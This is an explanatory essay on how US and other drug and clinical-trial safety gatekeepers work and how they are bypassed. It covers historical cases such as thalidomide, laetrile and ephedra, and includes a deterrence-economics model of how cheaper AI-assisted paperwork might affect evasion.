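# AI and the circumvention of drug and clinical safety regulation

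## What drug and clinical gatekeepers do, and how they are bypassed

In most countries, nobody may sell a new medicine or test one on people until someone with the power to refuse has reviewed the evidence and agreed. A gatekeeper is an institution or professional whose consent a person needs before testing, selling, prescribing or dispensing a treatment. In the United States, the gatekeepers are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is the federal drug regulator, and ethics committees, doctors and pharmacists. Bypass, or circumvention, means obtaining, selling or testing a treatment without the required consent, whether or not doing so breaks a law.

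People have bypassed drug and clinical controls for as long as the controls have existed, but it has tended to take a lot of work. Someone has to read the rules, draft the paperwork, find a willing doctor or set up a company abroad. AI systems can now do a good deal of that work. How much this matters depends on which controls were effective because bypassing them took so much effort, and which rely on something harder to imitate.

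### One drug through the gates

Before first testing a new drug in people, a company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND) with the animal results, the manufacturing details and the plan for the first trial. Under the federal rules in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects, so the company does not need explicit approval. The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends the trial. It can do this if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators lack the right training, or if the paperwork is misleading or too incomplete to assess. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of such problems, including animal data that do not support the planned dose, an impurity that might be harmful, and a plan to dose every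 volunteer at once with a drug that could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

The company also needs approval from an ethics review board before it begins research on people. In the United States, this is the institutional review board (IRB), which has at least five members, including scientists, doctors and lay people, according to FDA guidance. An IRB can approve a study, require changes or reject it, according to FDA's *Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) and Protection of Human Subjects in Clinical Trials*. Like the FDA, it reviews physical risk, but it also reads the consent forms. It can therefore catch a study that is scientifically sound but unfair to participants, for example because the form plays down a known danger.

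Trials then usually run in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to some 20 to 80 people, mainly to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand, and is likely to reveal side effects too uncommon to appear in phase 2 (Thind and Kowey, 2020, *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*). This sequence limits how many people a bad drug can reach before anyone notices. The company may not market the drug during the trials.

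If the results are good, the company applies to sell the drug. Premarket approval is the rule that a drug may go on sale only after a regulator has judged evidence of its safety and effectiveness. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The application must include full reports of the studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA tries to catch drugs that do more harm than good, drugs that don't work, and factories that cannot make the product consistently.

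The amount of evidence needed for the FDA to approve a drug has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onward, approvals most often rested on one study. By December 2026 a trade column, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, was advising companies on planning for the FDA's "one-trial approval standard". The number of trials alone does not determine the quality of the evidence, since one trial can be large and rigorous, but relying on a single trial leaves fewer chances to notice a fluke or a fabrication.

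An approved drug can still be wrong for a particular patient. The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for any drug that is unsafe without professional supervision, and a drug dispensed without one is considered "misbranded". The prescriber is responsible for catching reasons the drug would be wrong for the patient, such as a pregnancy, a second medicine or a wrong diagnosis. The pharmacist can catch forged prescriptions and the prescriber's mistakes.

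To stop people from bypassing these controls by importing drugs, the FDA reviews shipments at the border and can refuse those that appear adulterated, misbranded or unapproved, as its *Human Drug Imports* describes. The agency also has penalties for goods that get through and for domestic firms that break the rules. The AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*, which studies the FDA as a possible model for AI oversight, lists warning letters, recalls, import alerts (under which border officials detain a product automatically) and debarment, which shuts a person or company out of the regulated industry.

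In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency assesses the science and the European Commission grants the licence. The United Kingdom has left that system and licenses medicines through its own regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Another gatekeeper, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, then usually weighs a drug's cost against the years of healthy life it provides before the National Health Service decides whether to pay for it. This review is meant to prevent the health service from spending too much for too little benefit.

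Companies can choose where to run their first trial, and speed affects that choice. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, the acting head of the agency's biologics centre, wrote that phase 1 trials that may take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China, and that the FDA loses some of its ability to oversee safety when trials go overseas. The agency has responded by trying to shorten the process companies go through before a first trial in the United States. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) tells companies to stop sending more manufacturing data than a first trial needs, which the agency expects to save them 6 to 12 months. Wu (2026) reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* that on September 15, 2026 the agency formally launched a pilot that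 pairs drugmakers with research institutions to prepare their investigational new drug applications.

### Two disasters that built the system

In June 1937, before the IND or premarket approval existed, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts what followed. The firm's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked it for toxicity. Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". It killed 105 people, 71 adults and 34 children by the count in The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Many had taken it for nothing worse than a sore throat.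 The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to recovering the stock, and they retrieved all but about six of the 240 gallons.

Selling an untested, poisonous medicine was legal. The FDA could seize Massengill's product only because it was called an "elixir", which implied an alcoholic solution, and it contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no case.

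According to FDA historians, a bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for five years before the deaths led to its passage. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the FDA went from mainly confiscating bad drugs to increasingly overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

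The second disaster, thalidomide, tested that arrangement. In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell the sedative, which was already available in dozens of countries, where some doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence inadequate and withheld approval despite constant pressure from the company (FDA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*). About a year later, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb malformations. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with defects attributed to it.

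Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide for sale is the standard example of a gatekeeper doing the job, but the drug reached Americans anyway. While the application was pending, Richardson-Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients in so-called clinical trials, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of those later reported deformed infants. Nobody was responsible for blocking the testing, and no law required the doctors to record what they handed out or follow up with patients.

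The 1962 amendments to the Act closed that gap. A company had to give the FDA a detailed plan before testing a drug on people, and investigators had to keep records of who received it. Patients in trials had to give informed consent. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and an application no longer took effect automatically if the FDA did not reject it in time.

Tantibanchachai reports that FDA approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the decade after. Critics argued that the law was holding back useful medicines and raising prices, and that patients should be free to take any safe drug. The drop alone does not show how many of the missing drugs would have worked, since the amendments were meant to weed out ineffective ones. But a review process that stops bad treatments will also delay some good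 ones, and many of the people who bypass it are patients who think it is delaying a good treatment.

### Six routes round a gate

Most ways of doing so fall under one of six headings.

1. Relabel the product. A drug intended solely for test tubes or laboratory animals needs no IND, so a seller marks a vial as research material and sells it to people who will inject it. Open sale of this kind, for a use the law does not allow and often under a label that denies the use, is a grey market. Some stem cell clinics have made a related move by describing their product as a medical procedure and not a drug.
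2. Move abroad. A company runs its first human trial, or a clinic treats its foreign patients, in a country where review is lighter or faster.
3. Deceive the gatekeeper. A clinical investigator falsifies patient records, the AI Now Institute's own example of conduct that can lead to debarment.
4. Hire a compliant licensed intermediary. A doctor signs a prescription for anyone who sends in a form and a fee. The idea is old enough that the prescription statute has a clause on businesses that dispense drugs "pursuant to diagnosis by mail". Pharmacies can play the same part through compounding, the mixing of a medicine without premarket approval of the product, at times with fatal results.
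5. Do it oneself. A patient orders an unapproved drug from a foreign website and takes it with no doctor involved.
6. Get the law changed. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some seriously ill patients take drugs that have finished only phase 1, without asking the FDA.

Since 1987 the FDA has run an expanded access programme through which patients with no other option can apply for experimental drugs. Thind and Kowey report that between 2005 and 2015 it approved 99.7% of requests, in four days on average. The usual obstacle was the manufacturer, which might have little of the drug to spare or fear that a very sick patient's death would complicate its application for approval. The 2018 right-to-try law does not oblige manufacturers to supply anything. It removed the need for review by the FDA, which seldom refused requests but sometimes adjusted the dose or asked for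 closer monitoring. Supporters of the law could fairly answer that the approval rate covers only the requests doctors filed, and leaves out patients whose doctors were put off by the paperwork.

### Illegal evasion and lawful avoidance

Only some of these routes break the law. Falsifying trial records is illegal evasion. Running a trial in another country under that country's rules is lawful avoidance, and so is using the Right to Try Act. Prescribing an approved drug for a condition its label does not mention (off-label prescribing) is also lawful, since the IND rules expressly leave it to medical practice. A loophole, more narrowly, is an action that meets a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Off-label prescribing hardly qualifies, because its exemption is deliberate. The research label on a grey-market vial often fails even as a loophole, because the research exemption covers only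 drugs intended *solely* for laboratory tests, and a seller who knows that customers inject the product cannot meet that wording.

FDA's *Personal Importation* explains that bringing in an unapproved drug for one's own use is illegal in most circumstances. Staff may still let the drug through, though it remains illegal. For a serious condition, they look for a combination of factors, including that effective treatment may be unavailable in the US, that nobody is promoting the product to US residents, and that the quantity is generally no more than three months' supply.

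Legality is a poor guide to danger. Massengill broke the law only by calling its product an "elixir", and Richardson-Merrell could give thalidomide to thousands of patients because no rule prohibited it. But a traveller who brings home a medicine approved by a competent foreign regulator may be breaking American law at little risk to anyone. Whether a bypass is legal matters more for deciding how to stop it. Inspectors and prosecutors can pursue evasion under existing rules, whereas a lawful gap stays open until someone rewrites the rule, which in 1938 and 1962 happened only after a disaster.

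Capable AI here means the language models and agents of the 2025 and 2026 generations that can research, plan, write and act over long tasks. It affects all six routes, though unevenly. As of December 2026, such a system can compare the trial rules of many countries for gaps, write the text of a web shop and answer its customers, draft a study protocol or a set of patient records that looks genuine, and fit a medical history to an online questionnaire. It can explain technical papers that once took training to read to someone acting alone, and draft a bill and letters in support for a lobbying group. It cannot hold a medical licence or lawfully sign a prescription, and a language model does not by itself produce a physical drug. Bypass by deception or relabelling consists largely of paperwork and persuasion, so AI could replace most of the labour on those routes. The others still need a physical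 product, a willing professional or a vote in a legislature.

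## How cheaper circumvention could weaken a safety gate: the theory

Cheaper paperwork may let many more people past some drug controls but few more past others. Legal theory about gatekeepers and economic theory about deterrence help identify the more vulnerable controls.

### Gatekeepers as enforcers

A government can punish wrongdoers directly or put pressure on the people whose help they need. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. For instance, a company that wants to sell shares needs an accountant to sign off on its figures, and an accountant who refuses can stop a fraud before any investor loses money. Kraakman used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties that give such people a reason to refuse.

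Darrow (2014), in *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers*, applied the idea to medicines. Some drug gatekeepers are public, such as the FDA, which acts because a statute requires it to and not from fear of a lawsuit. Others are private, such as doctors, who can withhold prescriptions, and insurers, who can withhold payment. Darrow points out that Kraakman's accountants withhold something the fraudster needs, whereas a doctor who won't prescribe a drug does little to stop the company from making it and mainly keeps a patient away from it. Darrow calls this withholding victims. Patients can easily get round the doctor's refusal if they can buy the drug elsewhere.

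Gatekeepers are also weaker when the people they judge can choose between them. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law review article on companies that police other companies, gives the example of Facebook, which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered to hire an outside auditor. If the auditor refused to sign off, Facebook could hire another. Patients who are refused a prescription can likewise try another doctor. Suppose nine doctors in ten would refuse a particular request, and each decides independently. A patient who asks 20 doctors has an 88% chance of getting the prescription, compared with 10% for a patient who asks only one. Few people would bother telling the same story 20 times, but an AI agent could do most of the work for them by filling in forms for online clinics.

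Most medicines pass several gatekeepers, which ought to help protect patients. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud, criticises earlier theory for assuming a single gatekeeper, when in practice several depend on each other. How much protection they give depends on the route a drug takes to the patient. If a company fools the FDA with falsified trial data, doctors and pharmacists will probably prescribe and dispense the drug because they rely on the FDA's judgment. A seller who labels a vial as research material and posts it to a customer bypasses all of these gatekeepers.

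Adding more gatekeepers is not always worthwhile, since each brings expense and delay. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that making gatekeepers liable is justified only if, together with penalties on wrongdoers, it deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives.

### Four costs of a bypass

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders have the same kinds of motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. The expected penalty depends on the probability of conviction, *p*, and the size of the punishment, *f*. For someone who is indifferent to risk, it equals *p* × *f*, so a 15% chance of a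 $10,000 fine counts as a cost of $1,500.

Becker defines *p* as the share of offences that end in conviction. If a regulator has only enough staff to handle a fixed number of cases, *p* falls when offences rise.

For a drug bypass, three other costs come on top of the expected penalty, and people pay them whether or not anyone catches them. A person will attempt the bypass if:

expected benefit > know-how + materials + intermediary + (*p* × *f*)

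Of the costs of circumvention, AI can most reduce know-how, which is the cost of working out what to do and preparing the documents. Know-how may be nearly the whole cost of a lawful route, since using a real gap in the rules carries no fine. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how this affects firms under the European Union's AI Act. Compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, and fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so a firm has reason to avoid the Act's requirements while still obeying its wording. Drug companies that face expensive trials and severe penalties are in much the same position, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI finds the gaps such companies would need.

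Materials are the drug itself and the equipment to make, store or ship it. AI can do little to lower their cost beyond helping a buyer compare sellers.

An intermediary is a doctor, pharmacist, clinic or payment company whose help the person needs. AI can make that help easier to get by finding the practitioner most likely to agree, or by writing a false medical history plausible enough to deceive an honest one into agreeing.

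AI could raise or lower the expected penalty for circumvention. More convincing paperwork lowers the chance of getting caught, but regulators can use AI too. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) attributes today's partial enforcement to the limits of human staff, and suggests that AI agents could one day detect and penalise even the most minor infractions. The article describes that prospect as dangerous in its own right, partly because people could no longer resist unjust laws.

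### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows how the four costs interact. Suppose 10,000 people expect to benefit from bypassing a drug control, by amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. Know-how costs $3,000, materials cost $2,500 and an intermediary charges $1,000, so a bypass costs $6,500 before any penalty. The regulator can catch 300 people a year and fines each $10,000.

Let *N* be the number of people who evade. Each has a 300/*N* chance of getting caught, so the expected penalty is $3,000,000/*N*. Because the benefits are spread evenly, each extra dollar of cost deters one person, so *N* = 10,000 − 6,500 − 3,000,000/*N*. One solution is *N* = 2,000. The regulator then catches 15% of evaders, the expected penalty is $1,500 and the full cost of evading is $8,000. Exactly 2,000 people expect to gain more than that.

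Now suppose AI cuts the cost of know-how from $3,000 to $500 and changes nothing else.

| Case | Know-how | Materials | Intermediary | Expected penalty | Full cost | People who evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $3,000 | $2,500 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $8,000 | 2,000 |
| With AI, 15% still caught | $500 | $2,500 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $5,500 | 4,500 |
| With AI, only 300 caught | $500 | $2,500 | $1,000 | about $550 | about $4,550 | about 5,450 |
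| Costly materials, before AI | $3,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 | any | at least $13,000 | 0 |
| Costly materials, with AI | $500 | $9,000 | $1,000 | any | at least $10,500 | 0 |

If the regulator kept catching 15% of evaders, their number would rise to 4,500. But that would take 675 cases a year, and the regulator can handle only 300. As more people evade, each one's risk of getting caught falls, which draws in more, until the number settles at about 5,450 and the risk at about 5.5%. Cheaper know-how accounts for 2,500 of the extra evaders, and the lower risk of getting caught accounts for the other 950 or so.

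The equation has a second solution, a tipping point at 1,500 evaders. If a crackdown briefly pushed the number below that, the 300 catches would be spread over so few people that the risk would be too high for most of them, and evaders would keep dropping out until none were left. With AI, the tipping point falls to about 550, so a regulator would have to scare off nine in ten evaders to start this collapse, rather than a quarter.

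When materials cost $9,000, AI doesn't lead anyone to bypass the control, because even the cheaper bypass costs more than anyone expects to gain from it. Materials are the binding input, the one whose cost keeps people out whatever happens to the other costs. Before AI, materials would have had to cost less than $6,000 for anyone to profit from a bypass, even with no enforcement. With AI, they only have to cost less than $8,500. A control can therefore look unaffected by AI for years and then fail when a factory abroad starts selling the drug cheaply. For the same reason, a government may do better to raise the cost of an input that AI can't supply than to try to keep know-how scarce, although users may switch to another product or route.

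The example's least realistic assumption is that benefits are spread evenly. Real patients' benefits may cluster, for instance because thousands of them have the same disease and would pay about the same amount for the same drug. A small fall in the cost of circumvention could then lead none of them to circumvent the gate, or nearly all of them at once.

The regulator could respond to cheap know-how by catching more people or by raising the fine. In the example, evasion would end if the regulator caught more than 900 people a year or set the fine above $30,000. Raising the fine looks far cheaper, but Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. He also cited studies of seven serious crimes in American states, which found that the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the size of the punishment did.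 Those crimes have little in common with selling drugs online, but a foreign seller no court can reach has even less reason to care about the size of the fine.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar view about companies deciding whether to obey a data law. In its illustration, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, and a company that fails to comply risks 3.5 billion rupees in fines and damage to its reputation. The company will comply if the chance of a breach that leads to a penalty is above 2.9%. Fines on that scale are large enough, so the outcome depends on whether the regulator can detect violations. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* describes deterrence as depending on authorities' ability to catch and punish offenders, or at least on people's belief that they will. If a control has worked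 mostly because of that belief, an AI system that accurately told would-be evaders how seldom the regulator acts could weaken it.

### When the gate does the harm

The number of people who bypass a control does not measure the harm they suffer or cause. The 2,000 evaders in the example might be taking poison, or a good drug that the FDA has not yet approved. Becker subtracts the gain to offenders from the harm to everyone else, then adds the cost of catching and punishing offenders. The level of enforcement that minimises this total will usually leave some offences unpunished.

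In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug works, had done more good than harm. As Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had been falling for useless drugs, demand for a new drug should have started high and dropped as they learned the truth. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that doctors had wasted little money on drugs that did not work. He also found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962, which he blamed on the new limits on what manufacturers could claim. Companies were also introducing far fewer new drugs, he found.

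Peltzman estimated that consumers saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million from fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. That left them $250 million to $350 million a year worse off. He was less sure about safety, but suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide disaster to get major new treatments sooner.

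The FDA defended the law at Senate hearings in 1973, saying that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important ones had stayed fairly steady for 22 years. Peltzman's model had allowed for the earlier decline, and he later replied that the FDA's test of importance was highly subjective. The agency also said that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that this is close to a tautology, because the FDA decides what counts as known.

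Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, raised a better objection when he questioned whether sales were evidence of a drug's value. He named a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought it should hardly be used. If doctors can keep prescribing a poor drug for years, steady demand doesn't show that the drug works. According to Seidman, doctors also relied heavily on manufacturers for information and generally learned little from their own experience without large controlled trials. These points undermine Peltzman's low estimate of waste before 1962. They also cast doubt on his estimate of the losses, since he valued the missing drugs by what doctors would have been willing to buy.

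William Wardell, a pharmacologist, avoided the problem by comparing the specific drugs that reached the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971. He found that the United States lagged well behind, and that getting drugs sooner had caused Britain only a little extra harm from side effects. The FDA took this more seriously, and a senior official later retracted the agency's denials of a drug lag. FDA staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already, had been able to block new heart drugs, and that the agency approved none between 1968 and 1972. Frances Kelsey had used similar discretion a few years earlier to keep thalidomide off the market.

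Officials also have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. In the 1970s, the FDA's commissioner complained that Congress had held many hearings to criticise approvals but, as far as the agency could find, none on a failure to approve. Patients injured by an approved drug can testify, while those who died waiting for one are mostly impossible to identify.

Mulligan (2022) points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that delay also encourages bypass, because many people waiting for an approved treatment turn to unsafe or ineffective ones outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Mulligan argues that a cost-benefit analysis of the agency is incomplete if it leaves out these treatments. In terms of the worked example, a slow review raises the benefit people expect from bypassing it. Approving good drugs faster could therefore reduce bypass without extra enforcement. Dropping the evidence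 requirement would also reduce bypass, but only by making the unsafe treatments legal.

### More drugs and rival regulators

AI could make this delay more harmful by increasing the number of useful drugs it holds up. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, forecast this in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* in September 2025. Ball expects companies to announce batches of promising new drugs every week, probably towards the end of the decade, while Americans get none of the benefit because the FDA's backlog is at a record high. In this scenario, a prominent Silicon Valley drug company threatens to move to a friendlier country, such as the United Arab Emirates, and may do so. Eventually the FDA tries to clear the backlog in a way that many people consider reckless. Ball calls the scenario a rough guess and considers parts of it too speculative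 to base policy on.

The economist Alex Tabarrok agreed in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA*, and added that cheaper drug candidates will make other regulators more competitive with the FDA. His main example is China, which has a large domestic market and has streamlined its approvals. He also thinks AI will make randomised trials less important, because they measure average effects and future drugs may each suit only a few patients. He compares this to car repair, where a mechanic who has diagnosed a fault fixes it without running a trial first.

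Small groups of patients do pose a difficulty. Chicago Booth Review's *Regulation Threatens the Progress of Personalized Medicine* (2025) reports on research into lung cancer drugs aimed at particular genetic mutations. Over ten years, researchers ran 103 trials of treatments for a set of mutations found in 14.5% of patients, but only three treatments for a set found in 0.5% reached trials. The economists and cancer specialists who did the research propose that regulators approve an AI-assisted method of discovering drugs, once the method itself has been tested in clinical trials, instead of judging each resulting drug separately.

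The comparison with car repair is weaker. People designed the car and know what every part does, which is not true of the body. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed, according to Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 reply to similar predictions by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Teslo argues that trials do more than confirm a model's predictions. Early trials show how a drug and a disease behave in people, and AI systems trained mostly on cells and animals need that information to improve. Tabarrok's own best example supports the point. Doctors learned from a large clinical trial that dexamethasone, an old drug, worked against COVID-19, and Tabarrok notes that they began prescribing it within hours, with no new FDA approval.

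Even a very accurate model would not remove the wait. Teslo uses the example of osteoporosis, where tests in rats predict the results in people unusually well. About 84% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases, yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Teslo wants lighter rules for the first, small trials, similar to Australia's. Most such trials there need an ethics committee's approval, but the sponsor only has to notify the regulator.

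In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the legal scholar Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi suggest deciding case by case whether a drug needs a trial in patients. For a close copy of an existing biological medicine, laboratory comparison may leave so little doubt that another trial adds nothing. For an Alzheimer's drug with a target that nobody has tested in people, a high-confidence prediction from a model can't replace a trial. This seems better than keeping every trial or trusting the model, but someone still has to judge how much doubt remains, and companies will argue that there is very little.

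Ball's backlog had not appeared by 2026. The FDA reported a near-record number of new drug approvals for the previous year and said it had made its decisions faster than it had in a long time. But this does not yet test the forecast, because no AI-designed drug had been approved as of May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026). If AI speeds up discovery while trials stay slow, many more drugs will look promising but lack proof, and more patients will have a reason to try them early.

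A company that moves to the Emirates or China still has to satisfy a regulator there, but other sellers operate without any regulator's approval. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, says in Smithsonian magazine's *Peptides Are All the Rage* that a "new rival or parallel health system" is emerging, built on self-diagnosis and easy access to treatments. He was discussing the boom in unapproved peptides, short chains of amino acids that people buy online and inject in the hope of losing weight or healing injuries. In the same article, David Blumenthal, a former president of the Commonwealth Fund, a health research group, says that AI lets sellers produce clinical-sounding explanations, before-and-after advertisements and attractive web shops overnight. In the worked example, such advertising raises the benefit that buyers expect. If everyone expects $1,000 more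 benefit from a product, it attracts as many buyers as a $1,000 cut in the cost would, whether or not the product works.

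## Case histories: sellers who avoided drug approval

Five American cases from the past half-century show how sellers got products to patients without FDA approval. The sellers ranged from an underground chemist to licensed doctors, and they needed very different amounts of skill and money.

### Laetrile

In the 1970s, promoters sold laetrile, a substance from apricot pits that can release cyanide in the body, as a cure for cancer. They needed premarket approval and at first applied for it. Nightingale, an FDA official who testified against the drug in state legislatures, writes in *Laetrile* that their 1962 application said the drug relieved cancer symptoms, while their own literature said it killed cancer cells. In 1970 a California foundation applied to begin trials. The FDA first agreed and then refused, because animal tests suggested that the drug would not work and because the agency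 had questions about the study plan, according to the National Cancer Institute's review of the evidence. Nightingale writes that the FDA also refused because nobody was sure what laetrile was, and seized samples generally contained a related compound, amygdalin.

The promoters then used several methods at once to get around the FDA. They smuggled the drug in from Mexico, where it was legal, and sold a pill form as "vitamin B17", although the body doesn't need it and no recognised authority calls it a vitamin. They also went to court, a strategy that Rosen and Shorr (1979), in *Laetrile*, called an "end play around the FDA". In 1977 a federal judge in Oklahoma ordered the agency to allow laetrile imports for any patient whose doctor signed an affidavit that the patient was terminally ill. Backers also argued that the drug was old enough to be exempt from the approval rules. The FDA's commissioner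 rejected that claim in July 1977, partly because nobody had shown that the current product matched anything on sale before 1938 (*Rutherford v. United States*, W.D. Okla. 1977).

The promoters had most success with state legislatures. They sent a model bill to every state and teams of "experts" to testify for it. Minnesota's public radio network reported that 11 states had legalised laetrile by July 1977 (MPR, 1977), and Nightingale counts 24 with laws in its favour by October 1982. Some laws stopped medical boards from disciplining doctors who prescribed laetrile. Others allowed companies to make it, or declared that it was not a drug.

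None of this took much scientific skill. A vial cost less than a dollar to make, and patients paid up to $50 for three daily injections, according to Time's *Medicine*, a report on the indictment of 16 people for smuggling in 1976. Prosecutors alleged that the ring supplied about 10,000 patients a day and that some members had banked millions of dollars. The main expense was probably the political campaign, for which the promoters had volunteers. One group promoting the drug claimed 28,000 members.

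About 70,000 Americans had used laetrile by 1978. Nightingale records the deaths of two people at the height of the controversy, an infant who took the tablets and a young woman who drank the version meant for injection. The National Cancer Institute describes Mexican products with wrong labels and bacterial contamination. The drug probably did more harm by drawing people away from treatments that could have helped them, but nobody counted those patients, and their deaths would have looked like other deaths from cancer.

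Under public pressure, the institute looked for evidence that laetrile worked. It wrote to 385,000 doctors and 70,000 other health professionals asking for cases in which the drug had helped, and received only 93. An expert panel found that tumours had shrunk in six of them. The institute then paid for a trial in 178 patients with advanced cancer. Promoters had blamed earlier failures on damage from conventional treatment, so the researchers chose patients in good general condition, a third of whom had never had chemotherapy or radiotherapy. They also gave the patients the vitamins and special diet that promoters recommended.

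*A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer* (Moertel, Fleming and colleagues, 1982) concluded that the drug was toxic and did not work. Of the 175 patients whose results the researchers could assess, one had a tumour that shrank, and the improvement lasted ten weeks. Seven months after the course of injections ended, the cancer had progressed in every patient. Several had symptoms of cyanide poisoning or blood cyanide levels near the lethal range. Because the trial had no control group, it could not show whether laetrile slowed the disease slightly, but this matters much less for judging the claim that laetrile cured cancer, since no patient was cured.

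The Supreme Court had already ruled in 1979 that the law's safety and effectiveness requirements protect dying patients too. Its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, overturned the reasoning behind the affidavits, but the affidavit system lasted until a judge dissolved the injunctions in March 1984. No state passed a new laetrile law after the trial's results came out. Nightingale credits the trial with satisfying the public and the press, but also says the fad already seemed to be fading.

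### Ephedra

Laetrile's promoters tried to pass off a drug as a vitamin. In 1994 Congress made a similar move lawful for many products with the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act, which let companies sell herbs, vitamins and similar ingredients without first showing that they were safe or effective. To remove a supplement, the FDA had to show that it posed a significant or unreasonable risk. The maker could not claim that a supplement treated a disease, but could describe its effect on the body. Kauffman, MacLaughlin and colleagues (2024) note in *Fear, misinformation, and pharmaceutical messianism in the promotion of compounded bioidentical hormone therapy* that the public may not notice the difference between these two kinds of claim.

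Ephedra is a plant that contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises heart rate and blood pressure. Companies put it in capsules and sold it for weight loss and energy. A new synthetic drug with the same effects would have needed years of trials, but a supplement maker needed only a supply of the herb, a factory to fill the capsules and a carefully worded label, so most of its money could go into advertising.

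The FDA proposed limits on the dose of ephedra in 1997. Congress's auditors said the agency's evidence for those particular limits was weak, and in 2000 the agency withdrew most of the proposal. That year Christine Haller and Neal Benowitz published a review of 140 reports of harm that the FDA had received over 22 months. They judged that ephedra had definitely or probably caused 31% of the events and possibly caused another 31%. Ten people in those two groups died and 13 were permanently disabled.

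Such reports cannot show how risky a product is, because some people who take a popular stimulant will have heart attacks and strokes anyway. In 2003, Paul Shekelle's team pooled the randomised trials and found that users lost about 0.9 kg a month more than people on a placebo, but had two to three times the odds of palpitations and of psychiatric and stomach symptoms. The trials were too small to detect rare events such as strokes. Stephen Bent and colleagues compared calls to American poison centres with sales. Ephedra products made up less than 1% of herbal sales but 64% of the reported bad reactions to herbs. Publicity may have encouraged people to report reactions to ephedra more than to other herbs, though it would have to explain a very large gap.

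The companies knew more about the reported harms than the FDA did. Metabolife, the best-known seller, had told the agency it had received no reports of serious harm. In 2002 it handed over records of more than 14,000 complaints, and its founder later pleaded guilty to lying to the FDA. The law did not then require supplement makers to pass on such complaints, so the agency had to prove a risk while the company held much of the evidence.

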